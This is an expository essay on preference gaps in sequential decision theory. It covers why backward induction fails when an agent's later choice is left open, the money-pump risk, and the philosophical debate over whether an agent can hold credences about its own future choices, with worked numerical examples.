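# How an agent can predict its own later choice when its preferences leave that choice open

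## What a preference gap is and why it stops backward induction

Most practical decisions come in sequence, and an early decision often settles which options remain for a later one. Decision theory therefore usually advises an agent to predict what it will choose later and to use that prediction in choosing now. The agent normally bases the prediction on its own preferences, since it expects to choose whatever it prefers. Sometimes, though, it neither prefers one of the later options nor regards them as equally good. Its preferences then leave the later choice open, and it is unclear what the agent should predict or how it should choose now.

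### Preference, indifference and gaps

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) shows how this can happen. Kay can take a six-day beach holiday with her children or a two-month course in oil painting, and for her neither is better than the other. If the holiday is extended to seven days, she likes it more than the six-day one, but she still ranks neither it nor the course above the other. So she is not indifferent between the six-day holiday and the course, because if she were, the extra day would make her prefer the holiday.

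The philosopher Ruth Chang calls this pattern of reasoning the Small Improvement Argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* recounts the best-known version, Joseph Raz's, in which a person hesitates between becoming a lawyer and becoming a clarinettist. A slightly better legal career would still not be better than the musical one, so the original two careers cannot be equally good.

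Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, a book on whether exploitable preferences are irrational, defines the relevant notions from a single relation, "at least as preferred as":

- The agent **prefers** X to Y when X is at least as preferred as Y and Y is not at least as preferred as X.
- The agent is **indifferent** between X and Y when each is at least as preferred as the other.
- The agent has a **preference gap** between X and Y when neither is at least as preferred as the other.

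An agent with no preference gaps has complete preferences, and completeness is one of the axioms of expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk.

These definitions alone make little practical difference. Gustafsson points out that if an agent has orthodox preferences, relabelling all its indifferences as gaps would not make it more exploitable. The distinction matters when the options change slightly. A souring of an option is a version that is slightly worse in something the agent cares about and no better in anything. If an agent is indifferent between two options, any souring of one makes it prefer the other, whereas a gap survives at least some sourings. Kay's six-day holiday is a souring of the seven-day one, and she has a gap between each holiday and the painting course.

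### Choosing by looking ahead

Decision theorists draw a sequence of choices as a tree. At a choice node the agent chooses which branch to follow; at a chance node an event outside its choice settles what happens next. The agent also needs a rule for what it may do at a choice node. The rule that suits gaps best is maximality: an option is permitted exactly when the agent prefers no available option to it. The economist Amartya Sen contrasts this with optimization, under which a justified choice must be at least as good as every alternative. Kay has no such option, so an optimizing Kay could not justify going anywhere. Maximality permits both the holiday and the course, and is silent about which she will take. (Gustafsson would rather say that neither choice is irrational than that both are permitted, but his arguments don't depend on the difference.)

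Sophisticated choice means choosing now based on what one predicts one will choose later. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, illustrate it with Odysseus, who wants to hear the sirens. He would most like to sail past them untied and stay on board. He foresees that, untied, he would jump into the sea and drown, so he has his crew tie him to the mast. A naive chooser would have picked the plan he liked best, ignoring the fact that he would not carry it out.

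Backward induction turns this foresight into a procedure. The agent solves the last choices first, then uses each predicted choice to value the choices before it. Bradley and Steele give a small tree where everything goes smoothly. A fair coin selects one of two urns, X with ten black marbles or Y with ten white ones, and someone draws a marble from the selected urn. The agent may bet on black, gaining 3 if the marble is black and losing 1 if it is white, or decline and get 0. Before deciding about the bet it may also learn, free of charge, which urn the coin selected. Working from the end:

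1. If the agent has learned that the urn is X, betting brings 3 and declining brings 0. It will bet, so this node is worth 3.
2. If it has learned that the urn is Y, betting costs 1. It will decline, so this node is worth 0.
3. If it has not learned which urn it is, betting is worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1. It will bet, so this node is worth 1.
4. At the start, learning is worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5 and not learning is worth 1. The agent therefore learns first.

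Backward induction replaces a whole branch with a number at each step. *Subtree Perfectness, Backward Induction, and Normal-Extensive Form Equivalence* (Huntley and Troffaes, 2011) describes the classical method as replacing each final choice node with its maximum expected utility, which makes the nodes before it the final ones, and repeating this until the root is reached.

The numbers are a convenience, however. *Money-Pump Arguments* runs the same procedure on an agent with circular preferences, who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The agent holds A and expects three offers in a row: to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A−, a slightly soured A that it still prefers to B. It would accept the last offer. Accepting the second offer therefore amounts to choosing A−, and since the agent prefers C to A−, it would refuse. The first offer is then in effect a choice between C and A, and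 it accepts and keeps C. These preferences are about as disorderly as preferences get, yet the induction goes through, because every node yields exactly one predicted option. (The prediction at each node considers only what the agent can still reach from there, an assumption known as separability.)

### The two-node example

A gap removes the single predicted option. To see where, take an agent that cares about two goods, and write an outcome as a pair of amounts, so that (10,0) means ten units of the first good and none of the second. Give the first good a weight w and the second 1−w. An outcome (x,y) then scores wx + (1−w)y. The agent accepts every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 and favours none of them over the others. It prefers one option to another only if the first scores higher at every weight in that range. It will face three options:

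| Weight w | A = (10,0) | A− = (9,0) | B = (0,10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4 | 3.6 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 5.4 | 4 |

A scores 10w and A− scores 9w, so A scores higher at every weight and the agent prefers A. A− is a souring of A because it has one unit less of the first good and no more of any other.

A is ahead of B when 10w exceeds 10(1−w), that is, when w is above 0.5, and B is ahead when w is below 0.5. The range includes weights on both sides of 0.5, so the agent has a preference gap between A and B. A− beats B when 9w exceeds 10(1−w), which happens once w passes 10/19, or about 0.526. This crossing point is still well inside the range, so the gap remains after the souring. The gap would close if A's ten units of the first good were cut to fewer than 6⅔, because the agent would then prefer B at every weight in the range.

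The options can be arranged in a tree where, at node 1, the agent either stops with A or goes on to node 2, where it picks A− or B. There are no chance nodes, and the agent knows the whole tree and all its own preferences. Gustafsson calls a tree of this shape the Single-Souring Money Pump, because one can present it as two trades, first A for B and then B for A−.

Backward induction starts at node 2. The agent prefers neither A− nor B to the other, so maximality permits both, and the result is the set {A−, B}. At node 1, the agent should replace node 2 with the option it will take there and compare that option with A. If it will take A−, it must stop at node 1, because it prefers A to A−. If it will take B, it may stop or go on, because it has a preference gap between A and B. The induction breaks here because whether the agent may go on depends on which option it will take at node 2, and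 its preferences don't settle that.

Scoring the options doesn't let backward induction continue. At a weight of 0.4, going on is worth 3.6 or 6, depending on the choice at node 2, and stopping is worth 4. At 0.6, going on is worth 5.4 or 4, and stopping is worth 6. Bradley and Steele write about uncertain probabilities rather than uncertain weights, but their picture of the agent as a committee is helpful here too. Each member holds one precise view, and the committee has an overall preference only where its members are unanimous. A member with a weight of 0.4 would go on if the later choice were his alone, because he would take B and get 6. But the whole committee chooses at node 2, its members disagree there, and he can't know how they will resolve the disagreement.

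Bradley and Steele let the set travel back up the tree unresolved. They extend maximality so that one early option rules out another only if, for every member, the worst outcome it might lead to scores higher than the best outcome the other might lead to. In the two-node example, neither early option rules out the other. At a weight of 0.4, going on might bring 6, while stopping brings 4. At 0.6, going on brings at most 5.4, while stopping brings 6. The procedure therefore reaches the root but permits every option, so the agent may go on and then take A−.

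Huntley and Troffaes carry back sets of plans, where a plan specifies what to choose at every choice node the agent may reach. One of their examples has the same structure as this one. At node 2 considered alone, both A− and B are acceptable. In the whole tree, A− is ruled out because the agent prefers A, so the acceptable plans are those that end in A or in B. They find that, under maximality, this kind of backward induction gives the same list as comparing all the plans at once. Backward induction can therefore still sort plans when preferences have gaps, but it can't predict behaviour, because an agent that arrives at node 2 and looks only at A− and B may still take either. Huntley and Troffaes note that only the agent's own resolution holds it to a plan.

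### Why a tie does less harm

Indifference can also leave two options permitted at a later node, but this isn't a problem. Suppose a different agent has the single weight 0.5, and node 2 offers A− or (0,9). Both score 4.5. The agent may not know which it will take, but going on is worth 4.5 either way. Stopping with A is worth 5, so it stops. Huntley and Troffaes observe that when expected utility guides choice, all optimal options have the same expectation, so any one of them can represent the rest. Without expected utility, optimal options need not be equivalent in any sense.

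The modified tree does not help the agent with the range of weights in this way. That agent prefers A to A−, but A beats (0,9) only at weights above 9/19, about 0.474, so it has a gap between A and (0,9). The comparison at node 1 therefore still depends on what happens at node 2. If an agent with transitive preferences is indifferent between two options, anything it prefers to one it also prefers to the other. This substitution fails for gaps, since the agent prefers A to A− and has a gap between A− and B, yet does not prefer A to B.

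Ties cause trouble when there is a second player. In *On "Indifference" and Backward Induction in Games with Perfect Information*, Megiddo (2023) notes that a lone player can break a tie arbitrarily or at random, but in a game the way one player breaks a tie may matter a great deal to another. In his simplest example, the second player gets the same payoff from either of two moves, while the first player gets 1 from one and 0 from the other. The first player has to move without knowing which the second will choose. According to Megiddo, the theorems that derive backward induction from common knowledge of rationality assume that no player is ever indifferent between two outcomes. When ties are allowed, the procedure in *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) returns a set of possible outcomes for each position in the game.

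A preference gap puts a single agent in the first player's position with respect to its own later choice. At node 2, the agent must pick either A− or B and has no preference between them, but which one it will pick matters at node 1 because A− and B compare differently with A.

### Why self-knowledge would not help

The prediction fails because the agent has no exact weight, not because it doesn't know its own preferences well enough. Suppose it did have an exact weight between 0.4 and 0.6 but didn't know what it was. Its preferences would then settle the choice at node 2. It would choose A− if the weight were above 10/19 and B if it were below. If the agent thought every weight in the range equally likely, it could give A− a probability of 7/19, about 0.37, and treat its later choice like any other uncertain event.

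An agent with a gap already knows that it accepts the whole range of weights and favours none of them, so more introspection would not reveal a hidden weight. Derek Parfit took a similar view of imprecise comparisons of value, writing that the imprecision "is part of what we would know if we knew the full facts" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

Some philosophers doubt that there are any such cases. Some think that options that seem impossible to rank do have a ranking, but we don't know it. Others, including John Broome, think it is vague which ranking holds. If the first view were right about an agent's preferences, the agent would have a ranking it didn't know, and much of the difficulty would go away. Vagueness would help less, since an indeterminate ranking seems no better a basis for prediction than a missing one. But both views are about which options are better,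 and an agent could have gaps in its preferences even if the options themselves had a complete ranking.

The agent might still be able to predict its choice, but only on grounds other than its preferences between A− and B. It may know its own habits or, as Gustafsson allows, be certain that it will follow some tie-breaking rule. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent can properly assign probabilities to its own choices.

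### What can go wrong

The open prediction matters because it can leave the agent worse off. At node 1 the agent does not prefer A to B, so going on with a view to B looks acceptable. At node 2 it does not prefer B to A−, so taking A− looks acceptable too. If it does both, it ends up with nine units of the first good when it could have had ten without giving up anything else, which is worse on every weight it accepts.

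Broome gives another version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. God commands Abraham to take his son Isaac to a mountain and sacrifice him. Suppose that neither obeying God nor saving Isaac is better than the other, and that they are not equally good. Abraham may then reasonably set out. At the foot of the mountain he may reasonably turn back, since saving Isaac is still no worse than obeying God. But turning back there is definitely worse than refusing at home, because the journey has already damaged the trust between father and son. Refusing at home corresponds to A, turning back at the mountain to A−, and the sacrifice to B.

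The agent isn't forced into this result. Gustafsson points out that a trader trying to exploit it with the Single-Souring Money Pump might merely swap B for A, which need not profit the trader or hurt the agent, so the scheme is an unreliable way to extract money. But Abraham's loss doesn't require a trader, and an agent at node 1 that follows maximality one choice at a time can't be sure it will avoid A−.

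An agent can respond in four main ways. It can treat its later choice as a chance event, either assigning probabilities to A− and B or, in a proposal by Teddy Seidenfeld that Huntley and Troffaes describe, assuming complete ignorance of which it will choose. It can assume the worst, as in the precautionary backward induction of *Money-Pump Arguments*, and stop with A because going on might leave it with something it likes less than A and cannot get it anything it likes more. It can decide the later choice in advance by comparing whole plans, as in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, where the agent picks any currently acceptable plan that was not strictly dominated earlier by another currently acceptable plan. Or it can choose at random whenever it meets a gap, using odds it knows beforehand, so that it can work out at node 1 how likely it is to end up with A−.

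## Whether an agent can predict a choice it has yet to make

An agent that wants to treat its later choice as a chance event needs to know how likely it is to choose each option. Some philosophers hold that an agent cannot properly assign a probability to doing something while it is deciding whether to do it, a view known by Isaac Levi's slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction. If the same held for choices still to come, an agent at node 1 of the two-node example couldn't say how likely it was to take A− or B at node 2, and there would be no point in asking how it should use those probabilities.

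An own-choice credence is an agent's degree of confidence that it will make a particular choice. Wolfgang Spohn and Levi gave the main arguments against such credences, and most of the debate has been about choices where the agent prefers one option to the others. Several of these arguments become stronger or weaker when the agent has a preference gap.

### The betting argument

Philosophers often measure how strongly someone believes something by the bets she would accept. *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference* (Rabinowicz and Eriksson 2014) describes the standard version. A bet is fair for an agent if she would willingly take either side, and her betting rate is the price of a fair bet divided by the prize. If a bet pays a dollar when it rains and she would either buy or sell it for 70 cents, her betting rate for rain is 0.7, and on this account she believes to degree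 0.7 that it will rain.

Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, argued that the method breaks down when the bet is on the agent's own act. Suppose that doing X is worth 10 to an agent and doing Y is worth 8. Someone offers it an even-odds bet on Y, so that it wins the stake if it does Y and loses the same amount if it does X. The agent now has four options:

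| Option | Result with a stake of 4 | Result with a stake of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the bet and do Y | 12 | 9 |
| Accept the bet and do X | 6 | 9 |
| Decline the bet and do X | 10 | 10 |
| Decline the bet and do Y | 8 | 8 |

With a stake of 4, the agent does best to accept the bet on Y and do Y. With a stake of 1, it does best to decline the bet and do X. In an even-odds bet on rain, the size of the stake doesn't affect whether the agent should accept. An agent with credence p in rain expects to gain 2p − 1 times the stake, so it should accept whenever p is above 0.5. If we inferred the agent's credence in Y from its bets on Y, we would have to put it above 0.5 at a stake of 4 and below 0.5 at a stake of 1.

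Changing the odds doesn't help, because an agent that stood to win 4 by doing Y and lose 1,000 by doing X would still accept, do Y, and end up with 12. Only someone more than 99.6% sure of rain would bet on rain at those odds. Spohn concluded that an agent's willingness to bet on its own act depends only on the gain. The agent accepts if the gain is large enough to make Y the best option, and otherwise it declines. The bet is a payment for doing Y, so the agent's response doesn't show how likely it thought Y was.

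### The argument that the credence has no use

Spohn also argued that an agent choosing between X and Y has no use for the probability that it will choose X. The agent needs to know what each act would lead to and how much it would like the results. It then does what it likes most, "be its probability as it may". Since the probability doesn't affect what the agent prefers or chooses, an observer could never work it out, and Spohn saw no reason to include it in a model of the decision.

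White's *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning* illustrates the same point with someone who is lying in bed, wondering whether to get up, and thinks she will probably stay there. If she takes this prediction as a reason to get up, then the more it persuades her to get up, the less likely she is to stay in bed, and the reason disappears. Taking it as a reason to stay is no more sensible, because she can prove the prediction wrong by getting up whenever she likes.

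Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, gives a further argument, which combines the idea of a betting rate with a claim about what it is to have options. With the same values for X and Y, it runs as follows:

1. Someone offers the agent a bet that pays 5 if it does X. If it pays 4.99 for the bet and does X, it ends up with 10.01, which is more than it can get without the bet. The same reasoning works at every price below 5, so the agent's betting rate for X is 1.
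2. If betting rates are credences, the agent is certain that it will do X.
3. A deliberating agent must regard each of its options as something it might do. If it is certain that it will do X, then Y isn't one of its options.
4. This would happen wherever the agent's rules of choice exclude something. The permitted options would always be the same as the available ones, and the rules would never have anything to exclude.

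Levi takes it for granted that rules of choice must sometimes exclude an option, so he rejects the assumption that the agent has a credence about what it will choose. He thinks an agent can't use such credences to calculate expected values and that they have no other use, though he doesn't think an agent contradicts itself by having them.

### What the critics reply

Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, suggests that an agent can predict its own choice while deliberating. He replies to the betting argument that offering a bet sometimes changes how likely the event is. In such cases the agent's bets no longer reveal its probabilities, but it may still have them. Hájek gives an everyday example in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight. If he had a bet that paid a million dollars for falling asleep,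 he would lie awake worrying about it, and his confidence would drop. But he was confident before he had the bet. Spohn's table shows that bets are a bad measure of an agent's credences about its own choices, but it doesn't show that the agent has no such credences.

Rabinowicz also objects to the first step of Levi's argument. An agent might be willing to buy the bet and do X, yet unwilling to buy the bet considered on its own, because she doubts that she will do X. Levi answers that buying the bet and doing X is itself one of her options, so she can't doubt that she would carry it out. If she is considering the bet on its own, she must be wondering whether she will do X rather than deciding whether to do it, and Levi readily accepts that she can then assign a probability to doing X. This answer defends the argument by limiting it to the choice the agent is making at that moment.

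Rabinowicz's other objection is that if X and Y were equally good, Levi's reasoning would make the agent certain of doing X and also certain of doing Y. Levi agrees that this would be absurd. He replies that a tie fixes only the price of a bet that the agent will do one or the other, and leaves open the price of a bet on each alone.

At node 2 the agent can take A− or B, and maximality permits both. By Levi's reasoning, the agent should be certain that it will take one of them, which it already knew. Neither option is ruled out, so the contradiction doesn't arise. Hájek makes the general point that the argument covers only choices in which the rules exclude something. Levi's argument therefore gives no direct reason to deny that an agent at a preference gap can have a credence about its choice, even while making it. Levi could still insist on one rule about credences for every choice, and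 Spohn's objection that the credence has no use would apply at node 2 as it does anywhere else.

Bets are no better a measure of the agent's prediction when it has a gap between its options. Suppose someone at node 2 offers the agent a bet that adds one unit of each good if it takes B and removes one unit of each if it takes A−. Taking B with the bet gives (1,11), and taking A− without it gives (9,0). B with the bet scores higher when the weight on the first good is below 11/19 (about 0.579), and A− without the bet scores higher when the weight is above that, so the agent has a gap between them. Its preferences therefore don't determine whether it accepts the bet, just as they didn't determine its original choice.

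The decision theorist James M. Joyce defends credences about one's own choices on different grounds. He thinks an agent's beliefs about its own decisions are self-fulfilling, because believing that it has decided to do X helps cause it to do X. He also thinks an agent needs such beliefs to make a deliberate decision. He agrees with Spohn that they are never reasons for acting. In a passage quoted in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, a 2019 post by Amanda Askell, Joyce says that reasoning from "I am likely to do this" to "I should do this" is always fallacious. But he sees no need to ban the credences to prevent this fallacy, because they cancel out when an agent calculates expected utilities.

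However, the agent at node 1 can't use self-fulfilling beliefs to predict its choice at node 2. Once it is there, believing that it has decided on B would help make that true, and so would believing that it has decided on A−. Joyce's account explains how an agent can know what it is doing as it decides, but it gives the agent at node 1 no reason to expect one of these beliefs rather than the other.

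Hájek goes further and argues that agents should often have credences about their own choices. Someone choosing between red and white wine knows what she has ordered in the past, and she may notice a slight inclination towards the red that nobody else can detect. It would be odd if onlookers could estimate her choice and she, with better evidence, could not. Hájek adds that a ban on such credences would spread to other beliefs. If he is deciding between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq, the ban would also prevent him from having a credence that she will worry.

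He also rejects several steps of Levi's argument. A rational agent needn't be certain that it will choose rationally, and even if it is certain, it may not yet have worked out which option is rational. Someone who is certain that she won't order the white wine is still able to order it.

Finally, Hájek points to theories that use these credences. In Brian Skyrms's model of deliberation, an agent starts with a credence for each option, raises its credence in those that look better than its current position, and repeats this until one credence is close to 1. If the agent had a preference gap, this process would not settle which credence to raise, because the agent would raise its credence in B at a weight of 0.4 but in A− at 0.6.

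### How much of the dispute is about words

In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, Liu and Price (2019) think that people who disagree about whether an agent can predict its own choice often mean different things by "credence". In the theory Frank Ramsey set out in 1926, to have a credence is to be disposed to choose some gambles over others. Liu and Price compare the agent's choices to a bank of switches. The pattern of settings reveals what the agent believes about the world, but the theory cannot represent a belief about the settings, because a gamble on how the agent will set a switch only adds a prize for setting it that way.

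The theory is easy to extend, though. Liu and Price imagine an agent with a digital assistant that keeps a running estimate of what the agent will do. If the assistant's estimates count as the agent's credences wherever it has none of its own, the agent has own-choice credences. Liu and Price see the disagreement between Joyce and Levi in a similar way, since Joyce classes as beliefs some states that Ramsey would class as intentions. They also see some agreement, because Joyce holds that a deliberating agent may legitimately ignore any evidence about what it is likely to do, which they regard as essentially what the defenders of the slogan wanted.

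In their companion paper *Heart of DARCness* (2019), Liu and Price answer a further objection from Hájek. He argues that if the slogan were right, an agent's credences would vanish when it began to deliberate and reappear when it finished, without any new evidence. Liu and Price reply that this happens whenever someone takes time to think. They imagine a detective, Marple, who was 75% confident that the butler did it until she found new evidence. While she works out what the evidence means, it would be misleading to report her confidence as 75%, and there is no new figure to report yet.

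The comparison with Marple fits ordinary deliberation better than it fits a preferential gap. Marple can expect her thinking to produce a new credence. An agent at node 2 can finish comparing A− with B and still be permitted to choose either, so if it has no credence about which it will choose, unfinished deliberation isn't the reason.

### The choice being made and the choice to come

Defenders of the slogan mostly restrict it to the choice an agent is making now. Spohn says he can remark in advance that he is very unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter, but that the remark is out of place once he has to decide what to wear. Liu and Price quote a footnote in which Ramsey allows that someone can ask of a future voluntary act, "Shall I be able to keep it up?", though only by treating the future self as separate. White notes that Levi himself stresses the restriction.

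The argument about usefulness fails for the later choice, because whether going on at node 1 is a good choice depends on what the agent will do at node 2. Levi's argument fails too, because the agent's options at node 1 are stopping and going on, and both would still be available if it were certain of taking B later.

The betting argument is harder to limit to present choices. Liu and Price think bets can measure an agent's beliefs about its acts on other occasions, but Hájek observes that deliberation plays no part in the argument, so it should apply to future acts as well. He seems to be right when the agent will remember the bet. If it bets on Y today and chooses between X and Y tomorrow, a stake of 4 will still lead it to do Y. But if Rabinowicz is right about the link between bets and probabilities, this only makes the credence hard to measure.

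Levi's remarks on sequences of choices support the same division. He says that one proposition can describe an act in one decision problem and a state of the world in another. For example, "The agent takes B at node 2" describes a state of the world when the agent is at node 1 and an act when it is at node 2. In *Consequentialism and sequential choice*, Levi describes an early option whose sure consequence is that the agent faces a further choice. In these terms, the sure consequence of going on is that the agent faces a choice between A− and B, which leaves open which one it then takes.

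Levi draws the stronger conclusion that the crowding-out thesis rules out treating a tree as equivalent to a single choice among plans, as decision theorists often do. One way to see why is that the agent at node 1 would have to choose its act at node 2 as part of a plan and also predict it. Levi wants this result because he thinks that people with conflicting values can rationally lack a complete ranking of their options, and the economist Peter Hammond had used the equivalence to argue that they can't. Rabinowicz (2014) reports that Levi gives no weight to arguments that criticize an agent's preferences for the losses they lead to over a series of choices. For Levi, then, the risk of ending up with A− would be no objection to having the gap.

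If Levi is right, an agent can't freely combine treating its later choice as a chance event with comparing whole plans, because the first makes the choice something to predict and the second makes it part of what the agent decides now. An agent can choose from Huntley and Troffaes's list of acceptable plans only if it can settle its later act in advance.

### Two complications in Spohn's account

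Spohn's principle restricts which credences an agent may use even for later choices. He points out that if an event depends on the agent's present act, an unconditional probability for the event implies a probability for the act. Suppose the agent at node 1 gives a probability of 0.6 to taking B if it goes on, and a probability of 0.3 to ending up with B. It can't get B by stopping, so its probability of going on must be 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5. This is a credence about the choice it is now making, which Spohn forbids. To respect his principle, the agent should use only the conditional probability of 0.6, which is enough to evaluate going on.

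Spohn doesn't think his remark about shorts expresses a probability for an act. He reads it as a prediction that he is unlikely to find himself in a situation next winter where wearing shorts would be best, such as when it is over 20°C or someone offers him 1,000 marks. This reading works when the situation settles what he will do, but not at a gap. The agent at node 1 knows exactly what situation it will face at node 2, and neither option will be best there, so any informative credence it has must be about the act.

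Spohn's later work comes closer to what is needed. Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, builds models in which the agent represents its own decision situation, including its beliefs, desires and intentions, as a cause of what it does. In a model of this kind, two agents could have the same beliefs and desires at node 2 and still act differently because they had formed different intentions. (Whether an earlier intention gives the agent a reason to act on it later is a separate question.)

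### Predicting oneself without giving up responsibility

Another worry is that an agent that predicts what it will later freely do may be treating its own conduct as something that merely happens to it. White describes someone who would like to call her mother on Mother's Day but expects that she would say something cruel. It seems right for her not to call. Yet nothing prevents her from calling and being kind, so planning around her own cruelty can look like an evasion.

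White accepts predictions of this kind within limits. A person shouldn't use an expected lapse to gain something she would have to give up if she were better. In his example, Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and expects to betray a friend's confidence eventually, so he does it now to impress the people he is with. White thinks this is unjustified. It would be different if Pierre told the secret now because he would otherwise let it out later, when it would do his friend more harm.

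In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova thinks Hájek dismisses the worry about agency too quickly. In an example she takes from Berislav Marušić, someone who has kept about 30% of her exercise resolutions is thinking of training for a marathon. In a variant, she would certainly do the training, but she needs to win a place in a lottery with a 30% chance. A bookmaker should offer the same odds in both cases, but Vavova argues that the runner should regard them differently, because keeping up the training is up to her and winning the lottery isn't. If she treats her resolve as a lottery, she is mistaken about what she controls and may cause her own failure. Vavova doesn't conclude that the runner can have no credence about whether she will keep training. Her record can help her plan, for instance by showing that she needs support. Vavova thinks deliberation complicates prediction by changing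 the role that such evidence should play.

Vavova extends this to future selves, suggesting that predicting what one will do later is a problem when one is deliberating about it, but perhaps not when one is only forecasting. An agent at node 1 is doing something in between, since it forecasts its choice at node 2 to decide whether to go there. Her argument would lead the agent to ask why it doesn't simply decide on B now.

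In *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) argues that an agent can predict a choice while still deciding what to do. She distinguishes prediction from decision by the reasons each rests on. A player who predicts that she will lose a match relies on evidence that her opponent is better, whereas a player who decides to lose relies on what she sees as the advantages of losing. Evidence about what an agent will do never amounts to a decision, however strong it is, but she can have that evidence and still decide. For example, someone who is still weighing whether to adopt a child may believe a close friend who tells her that she will. She is confident of the outcome and also knows that it depends on her decision. If Hieronymi is right, Levi is wrong to say that a deliberating agent must regard every option as something it might do.

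Hieronymi sees a problem only when a person predicts that she will do one thing but wants herself to do another. The Mother's Day and marathon cases both fit this description. Node 2 doesn't, because the agent's preferences favour neither A− nor B, so taking either wouldn't go against its own judgement. White's rule against profiting from a lapse hardly applies here. If anything has gone wrong when the agent ends up with A−, the fault lies in the combination of its two choices.

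But the easy cases aren't a model for a gap either. The friend's prediction is reliable because she knows which reasons will eventually persuade the person deciding. At node 2, even someone who knew all of the agent's reasons would not know which option it would take.

### Agents that defy predictions

Askell suggests that if an agent is free to choose, neither an observer nor the agent itself can always predict its choice, even with full information about the agent and its situation, and even if the agent uses no random procedure. Her example is Bob, who sees a machine's prediction before he acts. If the machine gives a probability of at least 50% that he will do something, he doesn't do it; otherwise he does. The machine is 99% accurate when Bob can't see its predictions, but no probability it shows him will favor what he then does. The argument resembles the proof that no computer program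 can determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop.

Bob could also be his own predictor, which would make his case relevant to the two-node example. Suppose an agent at node 1 predicts that it will take B, then takes A− at node 2 because it remembers that prediction. When an agent prefers one option, defying a prediction usually means accepting something it likes less. At a preferential gap, the agent's preferences permit either option, so it can defy its prediction without going against any preference between them. It could just as well habitually do what it predicted, in which case any firm prediction it makes will come true.

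Bob, however, is unpredictable for a different reason than an agent with a preference gap. He follows a definite rule and is hard to predict only because he sees the prediction. When an agent has a gap, its preferences don't settle its choice whether or not anyone tells it a prediction, but someone who knew the rest of its workings might still predict the choice well. Askell thinks her limit may not be much of a worry, since it applies where a prediction affects the outcome being predicted.

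Her example also qualifies the claim that credences about one's own choice are useless in making it. If Bob enjoys doing the opposite of what he expected, his expectation affects how much he will enjoy each option, so he isn't making a mistake by taking it into account.

### What an agent facing a gap may assume

An agent at node 1 may normally assume that it will take a permitted option at node 2. If node 2 also offered (8,0), the agent could leave that option out of its planning, since it prefers A−. But Hájek points out that rational agents can doubt their own rationality, so an agent with a record of choosing options that aren't permitted should drop this assumption.

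The agent may also have a credence about which permitted option it will take, conditional on going on. None of the arguments for crowding out excludes this. But the agent needs evidence for any particular figure, such as a record of similar choices or knowledge of how it breaks deadlocks, and its preferences between A− and B don't provide that evidence. Without it, the agent may have no exact figure to use, and Levi allows an agent's credences about its own acts to be indeterminate when it isn't deliberating about them.

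Hájek suggests that someone choosing between left and right in the middle of a maze might reasonably start with a probability of one half for each. This starting point is less clearly suited to a preference gap. Left and right may be alike in every respect the person knows about, while A− and B offer different goods, and an agent's lack of preference between them is no evidence that it will take them equally often. An agent that has nearly always taken the good A− offers in similar cases can still have a preference gap at node 2, but it should expect to take A−.

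## Treating the later choice as a chance event

An agent at node 1 that has a credence about what it will do at node 2 can use it just as it would use a credence about the weather. It still has to choose when it gets there, but in its planning the choice becomes a chance event. (Levi's ban on own-choice credences is no obstacle, since it covers only the options the agent is deciding between now.) The procedure has four steps:

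1. List the options that maximality permits at the later node.
2. Assign each of them a credence, conditional on reaching that node, so that the credences add up to 1.
3. Replace the choice node with a chance node that has these credences as its probabilities.
4. Compare the resulting lottery with the alternative at every weight in the range. The agent prefers one of them only if it scores higher at every weight.

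Some computer models of planning treat an agent's later choice as a chance event. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), a simulated agent values an act partly by what it expects to do afterwards, and it treats each later act as a random draw with probabilities set by its own choice rule. It may be wrong about that rule. The "Naive" agent gives less weight to delayed rewards and assumes that its later self will give them the same weight as it does now. The "Sophisticated" agent predicts itself correctly. In both cases, the probabilities come from the agent's expected utilities. An agent with a preference gap has no single expected utility for A− or for B, so its probabilities must come from somewhere else.

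### The two-node example with a credence

Let p be the agent's credence that it will choose B if it goes on. At a weight of w on the first good, B scores 10(1−w) and A− scores 9w, so going on scores

10p(1−w) + 9(1−p)w,

while stopping scores 10w. Some values are:

| Option | Score at w = 0.4 | Score at w = 0.5 | Score at w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going on, p = 0.1 | 3.84 | 4.55 | 5.26 |
| Going on, p = 1/6 | 4.00 | 4.58 | 5.17 |
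| Going on, p = 0.5 | 4.80 | 4.75 | 4.70 |
| Going on, p = 0.9 | 5.76 | 4.95 | 4.14 |
| Stopping | 4.00 | 5.00 | 6.00 |

On average, an agent that goes on loses 1 + 9p units of the first good and gains 10p units of the second. The weight most favourable to going on is 0.4. At that weight, a unit of the second good is worth 1.5 units of the first, so going on is better when 15p is greater than 1 + 9p, which means p is above 1/6. If p is below 1/6, stopping is better at every weight, so the agent prefers to stop.

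At a weight of 0.6, a unit of the second good is worth only two-thirds of a unit of the first. The 10p units are then worth about 6.7p, which is less than 1 + 9p whatever p is. The agent therefore never prefers going on, even if it is certain that it will take B. When p is above 1/6 it has a preference gap between going on and stopping, and maximality permits both. (At exactly 1/6 the two tie at a weight of 0.4, which is enough to prevent a preference for stopping.)

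The figure of 1/6 depends on how much worse A− is than A and on the range of weights the agent accepts. The agent could go on with a credence in B of about 2% if A− were a tenth of a unit worse than A, but would need at least 37.5% if it were three units worse. An agent that accepted only the weights from 0.45 to 0.55 would need a credence of about 31%, so the more undecided an agent is between the two goods, the less confident of B it has to be.

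### Where the credence could come from

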